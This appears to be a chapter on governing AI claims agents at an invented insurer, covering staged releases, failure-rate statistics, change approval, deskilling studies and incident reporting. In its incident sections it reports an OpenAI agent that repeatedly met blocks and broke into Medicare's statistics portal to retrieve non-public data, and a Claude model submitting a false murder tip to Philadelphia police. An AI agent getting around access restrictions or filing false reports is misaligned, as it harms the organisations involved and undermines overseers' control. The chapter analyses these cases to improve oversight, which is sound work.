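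A new model version is easy to underestimate because it changes nothing in the insurer's own files. In TechTarget's *The AI agent governance gap*, the head of Roval describes how an upgrade can make a model slightly more confident. The agent then takes a decision that the old version would have left alone, and staff struggle to work out why. Roval sells AI governance software, so it profits if this problem seems difficult, but a newer Claude model also did worse than an older one on SOP-Bench.

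A vendor may also change a model without telling anyone. The insurer can ask for a fixed model version in its contract, and its weekly rerun of 200 old claims may reveal a silent change. If the change alters 1 per cent of decisions, there is an 87 per cent chance that it alters at least one of the 200. But the agent's answers vary a little even when the model has not changed, so the insurer first has to run the set several times to measure this variation. If four answers usually differ between runs, five differences are within the normal range, but 20 are a reason to treat the agent as a new version, regardless of the vendor's release notes.

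### Trial runs and gradual release

In a shadow run, the new version works on real claims but its decisions have no effect. The old version, or an adjuster who cannot see the new version's answer, decides each claim, and the insurer compares the two decisions.

Duke University's hospital did something similar with Sepsis Watch, a system that warns staff when a patient may be developing sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. *The Human Body is a Black Box* (Sendak, Futoma and colleagues, 2019) describes a three-month silent period before the launch. The first four users were clinical experts who had helped design the system and could later train others. The hospital then gave it to a small group of nurses, and their comments after a month led to a handful of changes in how the nurses worked. The team had also publicly registered its goals in advance and talked frankly about switching the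 system off if it did not meet them.

A shadow run cannot reveal every fault, because the new version sends no letters that customers might misunderstand and makes no payments that it might duplicate. The next step is therefore a gradual release, in which the new version handles a small share of claims for real. The insurer should choose these claims at random, because a team choosing them by hand may pick easy ones. The old version handles the rest during the same weeks, so the insurer can compare the two fairly. For example, if refusals rise under both versions after a storm, the storm is the likely cause.

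### How many clean cases are enough

Li and Zhao's formula for deciding when to stop looking for new questions can also put an upper limit on an agent's failure rate. After *n* claims without a failure, the insurer can be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below about 3/*n*, a result statisticians call the rule of three. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which falls to 5 per cent when *p* is close to 3/*n* because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

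The insurer needs 3,000 claims without a failure to put the upper limit on the failure rate at 0.1 per cent. If the new version handles 5 per cent of the 2,000 claims received each day, reaching that number takes 30 days. Even a failure rate of 0.1 per cent would mean two failures a day once the new version handles every claim.

This is a demanding test. The agent that refused the ceiling claim made about three wrong refusals in every 2,000 claims, so it would have had only about a 1 per cent chance of getting through 3,000 without one. After a single failure, the true rate could still be 0.1 per cent or lower, but the insurer would need about 4,750 claims in total, or 48 days, with no second failure to establish the same limit. It should set the rules for extending the trial before it starts, because a team that extends the trial after each failure until the figures look good cannot claim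 95 per cent confidence.

The most important assumption is that the cases are independent. They might not be: the agent might get all of one plumbing firm's claims right or all of them wrong, depending on whether it reads that firm's report form correctly. If the 3,000 claims come in such groups of ten, they count as only 300 independent cases, and the limit rises to 1 per cent.

The cases must also be typical of the work to come. A trial in a mild month will include few claims for frozen pipes. Rare kinds of claim get little testing even in a large trial. Leaks make up about one claim in 20, so 3,000 claims include only about 150 leaks, and the limit for leaks alone is 2 per cent.

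Somebody also has to notice the failures. Reading 100 claims a day takes one adjuster more than eight hours, and if the adjuster catches only two thirds of the mistakes, the limit rises from 0.1 to 0.15 per cent. Finally, the agent has to stay the same throughout. If the software team rewrites an instruction on day 20, the count starts again.

### Going back to the old version

Before the release, the insurer should decide what would make it reverse the change, such as one payment to the wrong customer or a certain number of overturned refusals. It should keep the old model, instructions and settings together, because the old instructions combined with the new model would be a third agent that nobody has tested. It should also ask how long the vendor will keep the old model running, because once that model is withdrawn, the only fallback is to have people handle the claims.

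Reversing a release does not undo the letters and payments already sent, so adjusters may have to redo every claim the faulty version handled. If it handled 5 per cent of claims for ten days, there would be 1,000 to redo, which would take one adjuster about 11 working days at five minutes each. Ten days at full volume would leave 20,000, or about 220 working days. A gradual release therefore limits the harm and keeps the repair manageable.

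### Approval by outsiders

Much of the evidence on who should approve a change comes from software teams. Many organisations send each change to a change advisory board, a committee from outside the team that wrote it. *Streamlining change approval* reports findings from DORA, Google's research programme on how organisations release software. DORA's 2019 research linked approval by such boards or by senior managers to slower delivery, and found no evidence that more formal outside review was associated with fewer failed changes.

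*Accelerate*, a 2018 book by Nicole Forsgren, Jez Humble and Gene Kim, had reached a similar result. Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking* quotes the book's finding that outside approval was associated with slower and less frequent releases and slower recovery from faults, but was not correlated with the share of changes that failed. It also quotes an FCA review of financial firms, which found that the boards reviewing major changes approved over 90 per cent of them, and that some boards rejected none in 2019. A high approval rate alone does not prove that the boards were careless.

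One explanation is that people far from a change may not understand what it will do. Another is that slow approval leads teams to save up changes and release them together. Suppose the insurer's software team has to wait for a monthly meeting and releases ten changes at once. If refusals then rise, any of the ten could be the cause, and the team cannot easily reverse one without the other nine. DORA also warns that organisations often respond to failures by requiring more approval, which makes releases even larger.

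DORA recommends that a colleague review each change while the team is working on it, with automated tests to catch mistakes early. This still separates duties, because nobody approves their own work. Boards would still coordinate teams and decide questions such as whether an earlier launch is worth the extra risk.

These findings are correlations, which can hide a real benefit. Suppose one company has no board and a modern system in which 10 per cent of changes fail. Another has a fragile old system in which 20 per cent would fail, and it sets up a board that halves that rate. Both then have a failure rate of 10 per cent, so a researcher would find no link between boards and failures, even though the board prevented half of the second company's failures.

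Later results suggest that the way an organisation uses its board matters. Forrester's *The New Change Management* reports research that found a strong correlation between good change management and system availability. Sending every change to a board, whatever its risk, did not correlate with availability or with failed changes. These findings are also correlational, but they fit the idea that boards waste effort on harmless changes and have too little time left for dangerous ones.

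These studies' implications for AI agents are less clear. A bad software release is often easy to notice because a page stops loading or a payment fails, but an agent that starts to misread an exclusion keeps sending letters with no obvious sign of a fault. Much of an agent's work is also hard to test, so automated tests can replace less of the outside review. Still, the research gives the insurer good reason not to depend on a distant committee to find faults in an instruction. The reviewers should include an adjuster, since another programmer might also have thought the sentence about weeks was unnecessary.

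### What mechanisation did to the mines

A change can also pass every technical test and still damage the work around it. Talking About Organizations' *Sociotechnical Systems* summarises a 1951 study by the social scientist Eric Trist and the former miner Ken Bamforth of what happened when British coal mines brought in machinery. Under the older method, small teams dug coal from short faces, worked close together and did every task themselves. The mechanised "longwall" method spread the miners along one very long face and divided the work into three shifts, so no person or team could see the whole job. Morale fell, and the groups blamed one another and resisted the new system.

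The old teams had organised themselves by custom. Trist (1981), in *The evolution of socio-technical systems*, recalls that engineers planned the new organisation around what the machinery seemed to require and did not consider the effects on people. Output did not rise in step with mechanisation. Miners left for factory jobs, and absence among those who stayed averaged 20 per cent.

The machinery did not make this inevitable. In one Yorkshire seam, miners with union support revived the old custom of small, self-managing groups and adapted it to newer equipment. In *Alternative Work Organizations*, Trist, Higgin and colleagues later compared two longwalls with the same cutting technology and similar geology. On one, the men worked in 14 separate groups, each paid for its own task. On the other, 41 men formed a single team, shared their pay equally and rotated between jobs.

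| | Separate groups | One team |
|---|---|---|
| Absence | 20.0% of shifts | 8.2% of shifts |
| Work behind schedule at the end of the filling shift | 69% of cycles | 5% of cycles |
| Output, allowing for differences in coal and haulage | 78% of potential | 95% of potential |

When the work was split between separate groups, the coal cutters were paid by the yard and did not mind leaving some coal for the next group to dig out. About a quarter of all working time went on extra work that one group had made for another. The insurer could create the same problem by judging its agent on the number of claims it closes. The agent might then pass badly prepared files to the adjusters, and its results would not include the time they spent sorting out those files.

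The comparison covers only one pair of coal faces. Trist and colleagues concede that other separate-group faces worked better than the one they studied and that some single teams worked worse. The men in the single team had also chosen one another and had a different pay scheme, so the better results cannot be credited to rotation alone. Allsop and Wray, in *The Rise and Fall of Autonomous Group Working*, add that miners kept much of their independence through several new technologies but finally lost it with full automation that included surveillance.

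The study suggests looking for useful customs before an agent replaces part of the work. At the insurer, new adjusters may have learned their trade on small claims, and colleagues at neighbouring desks may have noticed when the same builder's name kept turning up. Neither custom is in the handbook. If the agent takes all the small claims, both could disappear without anyone deciding to end them.

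### The nurses behind Sepsis Watch

Staff at Duke had to develop new working practices to make an AI system useful. An earlier warning system had failed there. For some high-risk patients it showed an alert more than 100 times a day, and staff dismissed 86 per cent of the notifications. With the AI system, Sepsis Watch, a nurse from the hospital's rapid response team watched the warnings on a tablet and telephoned the emergency doctor about each high-risk patient, and the doctor decided on treatment. Only about one in five patients above the warning threshold had sepsis, so most of these calls were about patients who did not have it.

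The designers planned for nurses to read the warning and call the doctor, but nurses began opening the patient's full record first so that they could describe the case and answer the doctor's questions. Nurses also worked out how to bring a doctor an unwelcome warning from a machine. In *Repairing Innovation*, Elish and Watkins call this "repair work" because the system had disturbed the usual relations between nurses and doctors, which somebody then had to mend. They found that nurses did most of it and that such work often goes unseen and undervalued. In *Disruption and Repair*, a Data & Society talk about the same research, one example is nurses using what they knew about the team's schedules.

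Health Data Management's *Duke leverages AI to identify patients with early stage sepsis* reports that the share of patients who received the full recommended treatment rose from 28 per cent before the pilot to 63 per cent during it. These figures cannot show how much the model contributed, because there was no comparison group and the hospital introduced training, phone calls and closer tracking of treatment at the same time. Most of the people who wrote the 2019 account had also built the system, although an independently funded anthropologist carried out the interviews and observation.

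An organisation that plans staffing from the official steps will miss this kind of work. Suppose the insurer's agent passes 300 claims a day to adjusters. The insurer expects them to start where the agent stopped, but they first spend six minutes on each claim working out what the agent has already told the customer. That adds 30 hours of work a day, enough for four full-time adjusters the insurer has not budgeted for. A manager who sat with the adjusters for a day during the gradual release would probably notice the extra work.

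### Training, consultation and job cuts

Duke's preparations took a lot of people's time. The team trained nurses one to one during their shifts for the first two weeks, and the hospital created a full-time job to connect the developers with the staff. Two nurses helped design the system, and users' comments led to a new screen layout after two months. The emergency doctors, who never saw the screen, heard about the system at staff meetings. Many still didn't know about it in the first weeks, so the hospital had to tell them again. The insurer would most easily forget the staff who never use the agent but deal with its results, such as the people who answer complaints.

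This single case cannot show what would have happened without the nurses' involvement. Winby and Xu (2025), in *Human-Centered AI Maturity Model (HCAI-MM)*, recommend structured discussions in which users help decide how an AI system works and how their own jobs change. They propose the model but do not test whether such discussions improve results.

In some countries, consultation is a legal duty. German works councils, elected by employees, have a right to a say over technology that can monitor workers' behaviour or performance. An agent that records how often each adjuster overturns its decisions could fall under this rule. The EU's AI Act will also require employers to inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work, which is a weaker duty than consulting them.

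Consulting staff can correct a manager's picture of the work. In 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 45 customer-service jobs after introducing an AI system to answer calls. The employees' union objected that calls were increasing. In August the bank reversed the cuts, apologised and admitted that it had not properly considered everything relevant. The same year, the Swedish payments company Klarna began hiring people for customer service again, and its chief executive conceded that focusing too much on cost had lowered quality. Two well-known reversals do not show how often such cuts fail, since companies whose cuts work have little reason to explain them. But the Australian bank's staff knew how busy the phones were, and managers could easily have asked them before announcing the cuts.

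### Whether skills fade

Adjusters may lose their skill if they stop deciding claims. Some of the most direct evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors use a camera to look for growths in the bowel and AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined how doctors who regularly used such a system performed without it.

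The study covered 1,443 examinations that 19 experienced doctors in Poland performed without AI, some before their hospitals introduced it and some after. They found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4 per cent of the earlier examinations and 22.4 per cent of the later ones. HMP Global Learning Network's *AI exposure may reduce polyp detection skills* gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points for the fall.

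A before-and-after study cannot prove that AI caused the fall, because the later patients may have differed from the earlier ones or something else may have changed at the hospitals. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, also warns against blaming AI alone. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, concludes that such studies do not establish how large these effects are or how long they last.

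A later Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after their use of AI. It found no clear drop in how often they detected a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
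| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the less experienced doctors' improvement with AI was statistically significant. After losing the AI, neither group was significantly better or worse than at the start.

Both studies may be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when the researchers measured their work without it, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may therefore be temporary. Their trial was also too small to rule out a loss. The result for experienced doctors is consistent with a fall of about five percentage points, nearly as large as the one in Poland, and three of the less experienced doctors performed 25 or fewer examinations after the AI was removed.

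Like the Polish doctors, the insurer's adjusters would work with AI every day and have to manage without it when it fails. The insurer could have them judge 100 old claims before the agent's launch and another 100 of similar difficulty six months later. Spotting growths on a screen is very different from reading a policy, so the insurer can't use either study to predict how quickly an adjuster's judgement would fade.

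### Fast or staged adoption

Senior managers have reasons to hurry. The advice on Mondaq cites a survey of 300 executives at large companies, in which 94 per cent considered AI strategically important but only 7 per cent reported strong adoption across their whole organisation. More than half had found it harder than expected to extend their use of AI. If a new version of an agent is better than the old one, a slow release also leaves people with the worse version for longer.

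Suppose the old version wrongly refuses three claims a day. The new version either makes no such mistakes or misreads an exclusion and wrongly refuses 60 a day at full volume. Staff need five days to notice the fault and reverse the release. The number of wrong refusals during the rollout then depends on the plan:

| Plan | If the new version works | If it is faulty |
|---|---|---|
| Release to all claims at once | 0 | 300 |
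| 5% of claims for 30 days, then all | 86 | 29 |
| 5% of claims for 5 days, then all | 14 | 29 |

On these figures, the 30-day plan harms fewer customers than an immediate release only if the chance of a serious fault is above about 24 per cent. For the five-day plan, the threshold is 5 per cent. Most of the protection comes from the first few days, provided adjusters read every claim the new version handles, because a faulty version makes only three wrong refusals a day at 5 per cent of the volume.

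Five days are too few to rule out rarer faults, but the insurer can raise the new version's share of the work in steps. After 500 clean claims in the first five days, it could raise the share to 25 per cent. Five more days would add 2,500 claims and bring the total to 3,000 in ten days instead of 30. But six people would have to spend those second five days reading claims.

Staged adoption is more valuable for staffing decisions than for software releases, because staffing decisions are harder to reverse. The insurer can restore an old version of the agent within an hour if it has kept one, but it may need months to recruit and train an adjuster. I think it should release software in small, quick steps and move adjusters to other work much more slowly, starting only after the agent has handled a winter of burst-pipe claims.

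## Investigating incidents and learning from them

An AI agent can start making mistakes even if nobody has changed it. Suppose that on Monday 1 March 2027 the team that runs the invented insurer's phone app makes the policy number optional on the claims form, because customers keep mistyping it. Nobody tells the claims manager. About 20 customers a day leave the number out, so the claims agent looks up their policies by name. For three of the 20, it opens the policy of another customer with the same name, pays that person and sends them a letter about someone else's claim.

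On Friday 12 March a customer rings to ask why nobody has answered their claim. According to the file, the agent paid it a week ago. The employee taking the call sees that the money went to somebody in another city and reports an incident. By then the agent has handled 20,000 claims since the form changed.

### From complaint to closure

The insurer might divide the decisions like this:

| Step | Who decides | What the record must contain |
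|---|---|---|
| Stop the agent | The engineer on duty stops it; the claims manager decides what may restart | When it stopped and which claims it left unfinished |
| Preserve records | Head of technology | What the agent read, each tool call and result, the versions in use, and the bank's list of payments |
| Find affected customers | Risk staff approve the method | How the search worked and what it could have missed |
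| Give notice | Operations director, advised by the data protection officer | Whom the insurer told, when, and what it knew at the time |
| Put things right | Claims manager | The payment and apology to each customer |
| Find the causes | A risk officer who did not approve the agent | The evidence for each cause, and the explanations that failed |
| Change the controls | Claims manager, with the review board if the agent's access changes | The old control, the new one and the test of it |
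| Close the incident | Internal auditors | A repeat of the original search, with its result |

The engineer suspends all the agent's payments on Friday afternoon because nobody yet knows what is wrong. By Monday the software team has found the pattern, and the claims manager, who owns the agent, lets it resume paying claims that have a policy number. One adjuster handles the other 20 claims a day. Going back to an earlier release would not help, because the agent has not changed since February.

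Investigators have to save the records before anyone repairs the form, because a repair can overwrite the evidence and many systems delete old logs automatically. They also need a list of recent changes to every system the agent depends on, because the agent's log shows a normal-looking search that found a policy but does not record the new form.

One customer has complained, but the insurer has to find the others. A short program can check all 20,000 claims by comparing the customer who sent each one with the customer whose policy the agent opened. Reading a random 100 claims would not be enough, because even if all 100 were correct, up to 600 of the 20,000 could still be wrong by the rule of three. The program finds 30 mismatches. In 27 of them the agent paid the wrong person, an average of £250 each and £6,750 in total. The other three payments bounced because the accounts had closed,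 and adjusters paid the right customers by hand before any letter went out.

Each of the 27 letters disclosed details of one customer's home to another. UK law gives an organisation 72 hours after it becomes aware of such a breach to tell the data protection regulator, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. The insurer may not have finished counting by Monday afternoon, but it can report what it knows and add the rest later. It should also tell the 27 customers and pay them at once, without waiting to recover the money from the people who received it.

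"The agent chose the wrong policy" is accurate but doesn't show anyone what to change. The risk officer can restore the missing numbers in the 200 claims and rerun them. If the agent then opens the right policy every time, the mistake depended on the missing number. There were also three other causes: the search tool could read every customer's policy, which violated the principle of least privilege; the app team had no list of the agents that relied on its form; and three adjusters had corrected a bounced payment without telling anyone.

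Having the search tool return only policies that belong to the customer logged in to the app would be a stronger remedy than adding "make sure you have the right customer" to the agent's instructions. The agent register could also list the forms and systems each agent relies on, so that whoever changes one knows which owner to warn.

The auditors then wait a month and repeat the search. In those 20 working days about 400 more claims will arrive without a number, and at the old rate the agent would mishandle 60 of them. If the search finds no mishandled claims, the auditors can close the incident.

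### The Medicare portal

In the insurer's case, a customer knew that something was wrong. But in two real cases in 2026, the organisations whose websites an agent had misused did not notice until the company that ran the agent told them.

The first incident took place at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs it from almost 100 pages of messages that the government gave to parliament in November. Early on 19 June, an internal OpenAI agent that lacked the usual safeguards was researching medical spending. It failed to get non-public data from one government body, then broke into Medicare's statistics portal and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, after a review of billions of past test and training runs.

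At 2.42 am Australian time on 10 September, OpenAI emailed an address that Services Australia keeps for tip-offs from the public. Staff saw the email about 36 hours later, in a daily check of the inbox, and confirmed the weakness on 15 September. The Prime Minister's office learned of it nine days after the email arrived.

OpenAI said that its models had taken actions it did not intend, and that it had found no evidence of access to patient records. It attributed the gap between discovering the incident and giving notice to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*. In an apology published on 29 September, it accepted that it should have handled its response better.

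Prime Minister Anthony Albanese objected to the delay and to the use of a public mailbox. *Albanese calls OpenAI agent's Medicare breach 'unacceptable'* (Jose and Thomas, 2026) reports that he also wanted to know why the government's own systems had missed the breach. Ministers agreed that the portal held only aggregated figures, and Albanese later called the effect on privacy minor.

The agency's slow handling of the email suggests that the recipient of a notice needs a procedure too. In an earlier audit, the Australian National Audit Office (ANAO) recorded that 82 per cent of central government bodies assessed themselves as having an incident response plan. Such a plan is of little use if notices go to an inbox that staff open only once a day.

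### The Philadelphia tip

On 18 July, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website that collects information about unsolved murders. It wrote that it might have seen someone matching a description near the scene. Anthropic had set the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Its instructions prohibited logging in, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but not filling in forms, according to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*.

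Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September and told the police on 7 October. *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that they met the next day, and that Anthropic had ended the automated test and added a further check for future ones. The company said that this and similar incidents had minimal effects. *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (Anderson, 2026) reports that the company was also changing its training and had notified every government agency involved.

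The police found the false tip in a spam folder. It had never reached investigators, and the department had no sign that its systems had been breached. But the department called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable". Shore News Network's *AI Is Now Reporting Fake Murders in Philadelphia* quotes the department as saying that its own safeguards had limited the impact but did not make the false tip less serious.

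### Where the time went

| | Medicare portal | Philadelphia police site |
|---|---|---|
| Agent acted | 19 June | 18 July |
| Company found out | By 12 August | 28 September |
| Company gave notice | 10 September | 7 October |
| From action to discovery | Up to 54 days | 72 days |
| From discovery to notice | At least 29 days | 9 days |

In both cases, most of the delay came before the company discovered the incident. A rule requiring notice within three days of discovery would have cut OpenAI's total delay from 83 days to 57, but Anthropic's only from 81 to 75. Under such a rule, a company that never looks through its agents' records would also have the least to do. A deadline for notice therefore needs to come with a duty to monitor.

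At the time, the companies could choose whether to give notice. OpenAI and Anthropic both told Australia's parliament this and said they would welcome a law, according to Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review of the Medicare incident, though it did not publish the review's findings. It plans a new AI safety regulator and legislation in 2027.

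Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) sets out several recommendations, including that the government consider mandatory reporting with deadlines and explore protection for people who disclose incidents and near misses. Another is that it consider making it an offence for a developer to fail to take reasonable steps to prevent a model's harmful conduct. OpenAI will not face criminal penalties over the Medicare breach.

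These proposals are aimed at companies that develop the most advanced models, so a similar UK law might not cover an insurer that buys one. The insurer's own duties to report incidents come from data protection law and its financial regulators.

### Near misses

A near miss is an event that could have done harm but did not, either through luck or because a safeguard worked. The insurer's three bounced payments were near misses, because the accounts happened to be closed. The Philadelphia tip was a near miss for the murder investigation. The Medicare breach was not a near miss, because the agent obtained non-public data.

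Near misses are valuable because they often come before the harm. The first of the insurer's payments bounced on Wednesday 3 March. If the adjuster who dealt with it had reported it that day, the insurer could have stopped the agent after nine mix-ups instead of 30.

Jessica Rusu, the FCA's chief data officer, confirmed in a speech on 19 October, *Building the future of finance in the age of AI* (Rusu, 2026), that the regulator's existing rules on reporting major incidents will extend to significant AI failures and near misses. The Paypers (2026) says that firms' reporting "must" cover them. Rusu also called near-miss reporting for agents both a regulatory priority and an emerging national security priority. Neither wording of the reporting requirement defines a significant near miss, and a firm needs some threshold before it can train staff to report.

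If the threshold were too low, staff would report every payment over £500 that the payment system rejects, because each rejection prevents a possible loss. The important near misses would be hard to find among these reports. The insurer could ask its staff to report a near miss if only luck prevented the harm, only one safeguard was left, or the same thing has happened before. Staff would then leave a single rejected payment in the log but report even one bounced payment to a stranger to risk staff.

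An incident report should cover the case through to its outcome. Independent Australia's *AI near misses*, an opinion piece, proposes enough openness to show what went wrong, who noticed, who acted and whether the fix worked. An adjuster's note that reads "payment bounced, paid manually" covers only part of that.

### Reporting without blame

The adjusters who repaired the bounced payments may have kept quiet because they were busy, feared a reprimand, or did not want to get a colleague in the app team into trouble. If reporting a mistake leads to punishment, people will report fewer mistakes. But accountability in Bovens's sense includes possible consequences, so an organisation that promises never to punish anyone gives up part of it.

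Aviation has dealt with this conflict for decades. In December 1974 an airliner approaching Washington flew into a mountain, killing everyone on board. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had narrowly missed the same mountain after a similar misunderstanding. That airline warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach the crew that crashed. The United States set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976 so that such warnings would reach other airlines.

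Pilots, air traffic controllers and others send their reports to NASA, the space agency, which has no power to punish them and removes the names before it shares the lessons. The aviation regulator also waives the fine or suspension for a pilot who reports breaking a rule, but only if the breach was inadvertent and involved no crime or accident. The pilot must also have had no finding against them in the previous five years, and must have sent the report within ten days of the breach or of when they learned, or should have learned, of it. The regulator can still record that the pilot broke the rule.

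The conditions reflect the idea of a just culture, which the psychologist James Reason described in *Managing the Risks of Organizational Accidents* (1997). Staff can report honest errors without fear of punishment, but they can still be punished for recklessness, which means knowingly taking a serious and unjustified risk. One test is whether a colleague with the same training would probably have done the same in that situation. If so, punishing this person will not prevent the next mistake.

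At the insurer, the designer who made the policy number optional would pass that test, because no rule required anyone to warn the claims manager. The adjusters would probably pass too. A manager who kept the agent running to meet a target after receiving two reports of payments to strangers would fail it. Some cases are harder, such as a programmer who skips a required software test because everyone else on the team does. A reprimand would single out one person for a common habit, so the insurer should first find out why the team skips the software test.

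### Whether aviation's system works for agents

Investigating an agent's mistakes doesn't require the voluntary reporting used in aviation. NASA needs pilots to volunteer what happened because nobody else may have seen it. An agent has no licence or career to protect, and the insurer can record every tool call without asking for its consent. OpenAI found the Medicare breach by reviewing old runs, without relying on an agent to report it. Reviewing records works only for events that leave a recognisable trace, however, and the bounced payments looked routine until an adjuster opened the file.

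Investigators can't usefully apply the distinction between error and recklessness to the agent itself. Albanese said that the agent in the Medicare portal met repeated blocks and "didn't accept no for an answer". In an employee, that would be good evidence of recklessness. In an agent, it is a pattern of behaviour that the developer has to correct, and it doesn't show who deserves a reprimand. That depends on what the people involved knew about the agent's tendency to get around restrictions, and why they let it run with the safeguards it had. Anthropic's omission of forms from its instructions looks more like an error, but omitting them again in the next test would be hard to excuse.

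Incident reports can affect the careers of the people around an agent, and the owner's position is the most awkward. An adjuster may naturally report the claims agent's mistakes to the claims manager who owns it, but every report adds to the evidence that the manager supervised it badly. Reports should therefore go to risk staff. Removing names will not hide much, because the insurer has only one claims agent and everyone knows who owns it. Pilots have more anonymity because they report to an outside body about one flight among thousands. A scheme that pooled near misses from many insurers could also offer better anonymity, and might show that the same model had mixed up customers elsewhere.

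Such a scheme would also need a body to play NASA's role, because a firm that reports a near miss to the FCA is reporting to a regulator that can fine it. Australia has looked for a compromise. In 2023 its government planned a system for reporting ransomware attacks on a "no fault, no liability" basis, according to Computer Weekly's *Australia ups ante on cyber security*. For AI, a parliamentary committee has now proposed that regulators could not penalise companies using their mandatory reports of possible unauthorised activity. Regulators could still investigate independently and impose penalties based on other evidence. Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026) notes that the committee's recommendations do not change the law.

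Protecting a company that reports an incident is harder to justify than protecting a frightened employee who does. A large company has lawyers and can use a report as an easy way to limit its liability. The AI researcher Toby Walsh, whom Bot Mutiny quotes from the Guardian, thinks AI companies are too rich for fines to deter them and wants the people in charge to be criminally liable. That might make executives look harder for misbehaving agents, but it would also give them a strong reason not to write down what they find.

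Aviation's conditions are a sensible middle course because they reward prompt disclosure of honest mistakes and little else. Anthropic's nine days would have met the ten-day limit, counting from the day each company says it found out, but OpenAI's 29 or more would not. A strict regulator might argue that both should have found out sooner. The insurer could apply similar conditions to its own staff. Anyone who reports an honest mistake within ten days would still have to explain it, and the claims manager would still have to answer for the agent, but neither would lose a bonus or a job over that mistake. Hiding a mistake would be a disciplinary matter even if it had harmed nobody. The promise should cover the manager as well as the adjusters, because the agent's owner is best placed to hide its near misses.
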